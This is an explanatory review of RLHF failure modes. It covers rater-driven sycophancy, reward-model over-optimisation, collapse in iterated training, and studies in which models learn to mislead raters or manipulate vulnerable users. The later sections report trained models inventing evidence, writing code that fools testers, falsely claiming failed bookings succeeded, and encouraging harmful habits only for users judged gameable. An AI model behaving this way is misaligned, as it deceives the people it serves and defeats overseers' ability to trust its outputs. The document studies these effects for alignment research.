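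Endorsing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. Suppose 90% of endorsing answers each win 60% of comparisons with any correction, but the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1%. Endorsing answers then win 54% of comparisons, yet their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins.

When choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is still at least

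B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the fitted model's average error in predicting these choices, and all the real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.28.

The bias favours whatever the user believes, so it can reward opposite answers to two users who disagree. Shapira and colleagues suggest that it arises because raters may find agreement kinder or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when people rate answers to their own prompts. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

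### Why optimisation amplifies it

The first section gave the best policy under a KL penalty: each answer's starting probability, multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled. Shapira and colleagues describe the same policy by its tilt strength t, which is 1/β. For any measurable trait g of an answer, they prove that training changes its average by

Cov(g, exp(t × r)) / average of exp(t × r),

where r is the score, and the covariance and the average are both taken over answers from the starting policy. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to have larger values of exp(t × r). When t is small, the change is approximately t × Cov(g, r). The trait could be sycophancy, but equally length or the number of headings. Raters need not value the trait itself, since it grows whenever it goes along with something they reward.

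For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as endorsing the false belief, training multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀. Here m₁ is the average of exp(t × r) among answers that endorse the belief, and m₀ is the average among those that correct it.

Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and every endorsing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. With a tilt strength of 2, the odds of endorsement grow by a factor of exp(2 × 0.5), or e, from 0.43 to 1.16. The model then endorses the belief 54% of the time.

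| Penalty weight β | Tilt strength t | Rate of endorsement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 98.5% |

The increase is smaller when a model rarely endorses the belief at the start. If the initial rate were 1%, a tilt strength of 2 would raise it only to 2.7%.

Best-of-N selection amplifies the bias too. In the example, the system returns a correction only if all N draws are corrections. With four draws, the endorsement rate is therefore 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, no matter how small the score gap is.

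Real scores vary within each group, and the highest scores matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose every endorsing answer scores 1, while one in ten correcting answers scores 3 and the other correcting answers score 0. Endorsing answers score higher on average, and a tilt strength of 0.5 raises their rate from 30% to 34%. But a tilt strength of 2 lowers it to 7%, because training then strongly favours the few corrections that score 3. If a few flattering answers had very high scores instead, strong optimisation could raise the rate of endorsing answers.

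### The experiments

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour false agreement. In their prompts, the user asks a factual question and either adds a mistaken guess or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user's view and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models fitted to human comparisons.

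The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a second model. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and reduced it where correction had scored higher. The second model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

These results support the predicted direction of change, but the 30–40% is a rough estimate. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles, and the team did not control for length or emotional tone. In one sample prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing with that isn't really an error.

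### The minimal agreement penalty

The theory also gives a correction. On prompts with a false belief, developers subtract a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses it, where

λ = the larger of 0 and (1/t) × ln(m₁/m₀).

In the worked example this is (1/2) × ln(e), or 0.5, which cancels the score gap and returns endorsement to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that endorse the belief no more often than the starting model does. It leaves the relative probabilities within each group of answers unchanged, so training can still favour a clear correction over a confusing one.

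The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse, but the starting model's 30% remains. Developers would also need to know which prompts contain false beliefs and to detect agreement reliably, even when the model agrees only by omitting an objection. A policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Calculating a penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers propose a single average penalty, which would be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

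The paper does not test the minimal penalty in training. It cites earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account.

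The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

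The checks before release missed the problem for different reasons:

- Offline tests of behaviour and ability looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. These tests counted thumbs-up votes, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a model that pleased people would do well.
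- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early use had shown that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day began a full rollback to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems could block a launch even when A/B results were good.

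The episode fits the theory well, since the people pressing the buttons were judging replies to their own messages. It doesn't show how much the buttons contributed, because OpenAI published no experiment that separated their effect from that of the other changes.

### Raters under strain

Raters' working conditions might cause some biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that long exposure to distressing material shifts raters' choices towards answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Fatigue could also shift raters' choices in the same direction as one another, for example if tired raters relied more on length or tone. If fatigue only made raters choose at random, it would add random error rather than bias.

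Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The overall preference for that answer rises from 50% to 53%, and the score gap becomes 0.12. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a policy that had given the two answers equally often would give the comforting one 77% of the time. Collecting more labels in the same conditions would not remove the shift.

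Shared conditions also make the shift harder to estimate. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All these inputs are hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue for the effect but do not measure it. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. The best test would follow individual raters to see whether their choices drift as exposure accumulates, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions. Only companies with records of each rater's work could run it. Outsiders can check whether models are especially validating on distressing prompts, but a company might have intended that behaviour.

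### Corrections and what they cost

Length control is meant to remove the part of a score that comes from length alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier tests of two methods, balancing the lengths of answers in the training data and giving the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they also made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. This kind of correction would lower the score of a legal answer that needs another paragraph to explain an exception.

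The paper's main argument is that correcting one bias redirects optimisation towards others. The covariance result suggests that this happens because a policy that can no longer gain by writing more may still gain by adding headings or praise, if those correlate with higher scores.

Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with a simple added exchange, placed before the answer to be scored, in which the user asked the preference model's assistant for truthful replies. Best-of-N selection with this version of the preference model consistently gave less sycophantic answers than with the ordinary one, but it still fell well short of a perfect judge of truth.

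Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend changing the data instead, by recruiting more representative raters and including enough prompts where the right answer is to disagree. They have not trained a model on data rebalanced this way.

Replacing raters with an AI judge can reintroduce the same bias through the judge's instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction to avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

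They then trained a small Llama model on each rubric and on an opposite rubric. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rubrics that promoted these values, 36.9% with their opposites, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The largest difference was 6 points, for supportiveness. For 20 values picked at random, inappropriate agreement was sometimes higher with the rubric that promoted the value and sometimes higher with its opposite.

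## Optimising against a reward model

Training reinforces any behaviour that goes along with a high score, including behaviour that the judge scores highly by mistake. This effect is easiest to see in the simplest game, where a policy searches for outputs that a fixed judge scores highly.

### Why the top score is an overestimate

Suppose a judge scores five answers to a prompt:

| Answer | True quality | Judge's error | Score |
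|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| B | 6 | +2 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| E | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The errors average zero, so the judge is unbiased across the five answers. But B gets the top score, and the judge overrates it by 2 points. Choosing B instead of a random answer raises the score by 3 points but the quality by only 1. An answer can score highly because it is good or because it is overrated, so searching for high scores favours both.

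Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general case. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

s × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of quality and E the variance of the error. With equal variances, half of every above-average score is error. The best of 100 answers then has an average score of 3.5 but an average quality of 1.8, measured in standard deviations of quality.

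In this model a harder search always finds better answers, though not as good as their scores suggest. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse among the answers that a harder search turns up. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, such as a page of confident padding, which the judge overrates by 10 points. The true quality of these answers is 1 below average. With everything else unchanged, best-of-N selection gives:

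| Answers drawn (N) | KL divergence | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 9.0 | −1.0 |

A sample of ten responses rarely includes one that tricks the reward model, but a sample of 10,000 almost always does. Over-optimisation occurs when, as the sample grows, the highest score keeps rising while the quality of the top-scoring response rises and then falls below its starting level.

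It is also an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four types in 2018, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton apply these types to reward models. Selecting for noise, as in the first example, is the regressional type. Pushing answers beyond the range the judge was trained on, as in the second, is the extremal type. The causal type occurs when a symptom is mistaken for a cause. Informative answers may tend to be long, for example, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In the adversarial type, the policy manipulates the judge, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models were too weak to do this.

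### Quality rises, then falls

Measuring this with people would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

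The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- Best-of-N selection: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Under the first formula, which applies to best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The team chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

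Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same point, so KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods.

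Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that do without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not eliminate over-optimisation.

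A judge that is more accurate on a test set is not always safer to optimise against. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of generative reward models in which judges that reasoned before answering were consistently more accurate on validation tasks than judges that answered directly. That advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against the judges.

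Under the KL-penalised solution from the first section, overestimating an answer's score by one point multiplies that answer's probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, by about 55 when the penalty weight β is 0.25 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that, for the policy as a whole, the quality lost by optimising a flawed score instead of the true one also grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with 1/β.

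### How far the data can carry a policy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, in which the achievable gain in quality grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

Their model treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let K be the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Then no policy can improve on the starting policy's average quality by more than

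σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof sets two separate ceilings:

1. The KL ceiling. The starting policy chooses without information about quality, so the quality of its answers varies normally around the average. An inequality from information theory shows that a policy within KL distance K can raise that average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K).
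2. The data ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about any others, whose expected quality stays at the average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. The best of n normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, which gives the second term.

The data ceiling holds no matter how the developer uses the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to it. If raters compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, the developer can rank the whole set. Choosing the best relevant answer then achieves at least about 71% of the ceiling when the numbers are large. The law keeps the same form when the labels are noisy, provided they follow the Bradley–Terry model.

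A reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced the human raters and provided the "gold" scores. The team took 1,000 prompts from the Arena website, generated 600 answers to each with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and grouped them into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts, they then recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached as the number of answers per prompt increased to as many as 8,192.

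The square root of the logarithm fitted these peaks well. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, it explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for a straight line. Across all ten settings it explained between 94.7% and 99.2%, even though the noisy labels reversed a third of the clean ones. The experiment is less decisive about the exact curve, because each fit had two free constants and only ten points. A plain logarithm did about equally well for the smallest proxy, but the square root of the logarithm predicted better for the two larger ones.

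Where data is the limit, the gain is roughly proportional to √(ln M), so returns on additional comparisons diminish steeply. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 multiplies the gain by √(13.30/12.61), an increase of about 2.7%. Going to 3 million would increase it by 8.7%, and doubling it would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. These figures leave out the constant included in the fitted curves, so the percentages in the experiment would differ somewhat. The law also suggests that the KL budget should grow with ln M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

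### What a gold model leaves out

In these experiments the labels are correct by definition, so over-optimisation can come only from the small model's failure to copy the large one. With human raters there is a second gap, between what they choose and what they want, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton name its absence as the main limitation of their work. An answer that fools the rater would count as good in this setup. The next section covers such answers.

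A gold model also gives every answer a single number, so it cannot produce the cycles or divided votes described in earlier sections. The noise that Aouad and colleagues added depends only on the gap between two gold scores and does not favour features such as length. Because the gold model and the proxies are all language models, they may share mistakes. Both scores could then rise while people liked the answers less.

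The rise and fall in the gold score probably carries over to human preferences, since it needs only a reward model whose errors get worse far from its training data, but the location of the peak may not. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking the gold score, whereas a developer would have to pay raters to look for it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) described the evidence of over-optimisation with real raters as mostly anecdotal. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences to future work.

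### When the judge learns from the policy

Their law also assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing which answers are good. This assumption no longer holds when developers retrain the reward model on the latest policy's answers. Retraining also makes the judge a second player in the game.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this as a Stackelberg game. The policy leads by producing answers. The reward model follows by fitting itself to labels on those answers. Write θ for the policy's parameters, φ for the reward model's, and J for the KL-penalised average score. Since the retrained φ depends on θ, the full effect of a small change in the policy has two parts:

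dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ/dθ).

The first part is the standard policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, the steering term, measures how the policy's answers will change the reward model and how that change will affect the policy's later scores. Algorithms such as PPO use only the first part.

For a single answer, the steering term acts as a bonus or penalty added to the score. The term is negative if the reward model overrates the answer, because accurate labels on it will lower future scores, and positive if the reward model underrates it. A policy that took the term into account would therefore gain less from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. This depends on accurate labels, because the penalty disappears if raters overrate the answer too.

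Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" to describe what happens when the term is dropped. The policy moves towards answers that the judge overrates. Retraining corrects the judge's scores for those answers, but by then the policy has moved to others for which the judge has little data, and the cycle repeats. In a simulation with a known best action, the standard method approached that action and then drifted away, while a policy with the correction reached it.

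Collapse was avoidable even in the simulation. The reward model was a small network that kept only the 50 most recent examples. A larger network mostly prevented the collapse, and so did keeping all past data. Keeping 500 examples instead of 50 did not reliably help.

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an approximation of the steering term to the score:

corrected score = score − γ × (score − true quality) × g²,

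where g measures how strongly the answer's score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose answer A has a score of 8 and a true quality of 6, while B has a score of 7 and a quality of 7.5. If γ × g² is 1 for both, the corrected scores are 6 and 7.5, and B wins.

In this example the corrected score is the true quality. A developer who knew the true quality would not need a reward model, so the team also built a version that works without that knowledge. This version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If the update lowered an answer's score relative to a reference answer, the method treats the answer as probably still overrated.

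They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and training reinforced the one with the best score. A frozen copy of the same model supplied simulated human preferences. The trained policies then answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and a larger Qwen model compared their answers.

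| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction using estimated errors, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first row shows the clearer advantage, but that policy used the stand-in's preferences to choose among its answers, which standard training could not do. The second row is the fairer test, but its advantage is small. The paper's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The stand-in's preferences also reflected how predictable a text was to it, which is very different from human judgement. The experiment shows that the correction can run on a language model, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF suffers from collapse.

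### What fresh labels repair

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of retraining more directly. They ran four rounds of RLHF, each with new labels on answers to 1,000 prompts, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 410 million. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above that level even at high KL.

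Part of this improvement came from which outputs the new labels covered. A reward model trained only on the latest round's labels also avoided the severe drop, even though it had no more data than the first one. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, which is consistent with the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, where keeping all past data also helped.

The gains flattened after about three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had predicted this kind of pattern. If k rounds cover a total distance d, their formula adds b × d × ln k to the final gold score, so each extra round contributes less than the last. Retraining does not change the constant a, so the loss from selecting for ordinary noise stays the same.

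New labels correct the reward model, but they don't necessarily correct the policy trained against it. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original policy in every round. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, partly because its answers had become too uniform for further training to change much.

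Fresh labels also cannot remove a bias that the raters share, such as a preference for a confident tone. The gold model in this study had no such bias because its labels were correct by definition, so the results show the best case for retraining.

### Remedies and what they assume

Other remedies work without new labels. Each relies on a different assumption about the judge's errors:

| Remedy | Assumption about the errors |
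|---|---|
| KL limit | They are small near the starting policy and grow with distance |
| Averaging several reward models | They differ from one model to the next |
| Pessimism | They are largest where the reward models disagree |
| Reward shaping | They are small enough that amplifying the scores does more good than harm |

A KL limit does not correct the reward model's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", because the policy still maximises the same flawed score, only over a smaller range. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

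Averaging several reward models reduces only the error they don't share. If five models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.77, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.71. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that using the average leads to the ideal policy as the number of models grows, provided that the models' errors are unbiased and not shared.

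Real reward models share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that averaging reward models' scores helped more when the models had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in their final training. Some forms of reward hacking survived even with separate pretraining, because every model made similar mistakes.

Pessimistic rules lower an answer's score when the models disagree about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common rules are versions of one formula,

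−c × ln(average of exp(−r/c)),

where r runs over the models' scores and a smaller c means more caution. A very large c gives the plain average, and a c close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the average minus the variance divided by 2c, a rule that developers already used with a hand-picked weight on the variance.

Suppose eight of ten models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −1, for an average of 1.4. With c at 1, the full formula gives 0.43 and the variance rule gives 0.68. With c at 0.25, the full formula gives −0.60, but the variance rule gives −1.48, which is below every model's score, because the scores are far from normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles because they contain too little information to estimate anything finer. With five models, even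 the variance is uncertain by about 71%.

Coste and colleagues tested rules for combining the scores of five reward models, using labels from a gold model with 25% reversed at random. Under best-of-N selection, averaging the scores led to over-optimisation, while the lowest-score and variance rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the latter two rules needed a KL penalty weight of only 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced final quality.

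These results are more encouraging than those of Eisenstein and colleagues, perhaps because random reversals don't favour any particular feature of the text. If all ten models in the example had overrated an answer by the same amount, they would agree, and every pessimistic rule would return the inflated score. Pessimistic rules therefore offer little protection against a bias found throughout the training data, such as a preference for longer answers.

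*Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* points out that a KL limit, by keeping the policy close to its starting point, can preserve the starting policy's biases against what users want. The paper uses reward shaping to address this, and models the choice of reward as another Stackelberg game, in which the reward designer leads and the policy responds. Raising the rewards of preferred answers offsets the old bias but increases the risk of reward hacking, so the method looks for the best compromise. The paper reports win–tie rates above 66% against every baseline. These rates count ties as successes, so two equally good systems that tied a third of the time would each score 67%.

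## Answers that win approval without being better

The gold-model experiments in the previous section treated one model's scores as the truth. They could therefore show a policy exploiting a reward model trained to imitate those scores, but not errors in the scores themselves. When the scores come from people, a policy can exploit the reward model and also mislead the raters.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish an answer's true quality, the rating a person gives it and the score it receives in training. The error in a score then has two parts:

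score − quality = (score − rating) + (rating − quality).

A reward model's score can differ from human ratings because the model mistakenly gives a high score to an answer that people would reject. *reWordBench* (2025) tests for such mistakes by changing a reward model's input in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing it. Some leading reward models did worse than chance on the changed inputs. Raters can also mistakenly approve a wrong answer, so their rating doesn't match its quality.

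More ratings make the reward model better at predicting what raters will approve, but even a perfect copy of the raters would reproduce their mistakes. Suppose a policy cannot work out the answer to a question, and raters approve its wrong answers 40% of the time when it argues clumsily and 65% of the time when it argues well. A perfect copy of the raters would give the well-argued wrong answer a higher reward. Training reinforces whatever wins approval, so the policy can learn to argue well for wrong answers without any intention to deceive. Developers who spot-check the answers may be misled too.

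### Raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested this with human raters on two tasks. In question answering, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. In programming, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python solutions to algorithm problems. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all of them.

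The team trained the question-answering model with PPO against two reward models, a task-specific one that predicted people's judgements of arguments about such passages and a general one that predicted votes from the Arena website. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

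Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the arguments. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The team had trained a larger group and dropped people who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They judged outputs from both versions on 250 questions per task.

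| Training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs, so the extra approval went mainly to wrong answers. After training with the task-specific reward, raters judged answers less accurately than chance. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the arguments and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540).

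The raters' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before training, the question-answering model often invented irrelevant evidence or contradicted itself. After training, it invented statistics and chose quotations that fitted its answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which raters found hard to read, so they relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. It would have passed four randomly chosen official tests about 0.5% of the time.

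As a control, the team rewarded only correct answers during training, then had people judge the answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters approved far fewer wrong answers than after ordinary training. PPO alone therefore does not explain the effect, which probably comes from flaws in the ordinary training reward.

### Was the training realistic?

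Those flaws may have been much worse than in ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that neither reward model for question answering received the passage, so the reward models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. When GPT-4o compared the full and shortened texts, it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

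The critics then reran the training with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the whole passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they again hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. The critics defined reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and this no longer happened. But their definition would not cover a policy whose accuracy stays flat while its arguments become more convincing.

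According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that it had limited the information by design, because real raters also lack the time to check long texts. That is a fair reason to hide the passage from the reward model, but not to hide it from the policy.

The critics did not repeat the study with raters. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward or on programming, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The original measurements therefore still show that a policy rewarded for plausibility can become better at misleading real people. But they are weak evidence of how often standard RLHF does this, especially when the policy could earn the same reward by being right.

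*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a shopping test set, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The study did not retest whether raters could spot wrong answers.

### Learning which users to mislead

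Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers, and that this has happened in production systems. But those systems were trained on feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from feedback from paid raters. Carroll had earlier co-led an experiment on user feedback, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the reactions of simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the conversation from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations were treated as having received a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down. Training made replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely, and the cycle repeated with new conversations.

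| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a harmful habit | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket when the system fails | No mention of the failure | To say the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Asking whether to try something risky | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
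| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

At first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The team then changed the conversations about habits so that most users responded well only to sound advice. The model could read a short profile hinting at whether each user was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving the others appropriate advice.

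Even a small minority of gameable users can matter if a model can tell who they probably are. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and harmful advice gains as much approval from each of them as it loses from anyone else. Giving harmful advice to everyone would then lower total approval. But if a certain phrase appears in 90% of gameable users' profiles and 1% of other users', then about 65% of the people with that phrase are gameable, and giving harmful advice only to people with that phrase raises total approval. People with the phrase make up less than 3% of all users, so the model's average behaviour hardly changes.

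The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In one variant, gameable users liked red and other users liked blue, and the model learned the difference even faster. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

Safeguards worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set, but this did little to reduce the harm. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in the model trained with a user population in which 2% were gameable.

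All of this took place in a simulation. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users gameable, and they designed the booking system to always fail and risky choices to lead to good experiences. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a few real users respond this way. The experiment supports the claim that targeting can emerge, but it cannot show how common it would be. Real feedback may also be too sparse or inconsistent for a model to learn such a pattern. Testing this on people would be expensive and, with topics like addiction, ethically difficult.

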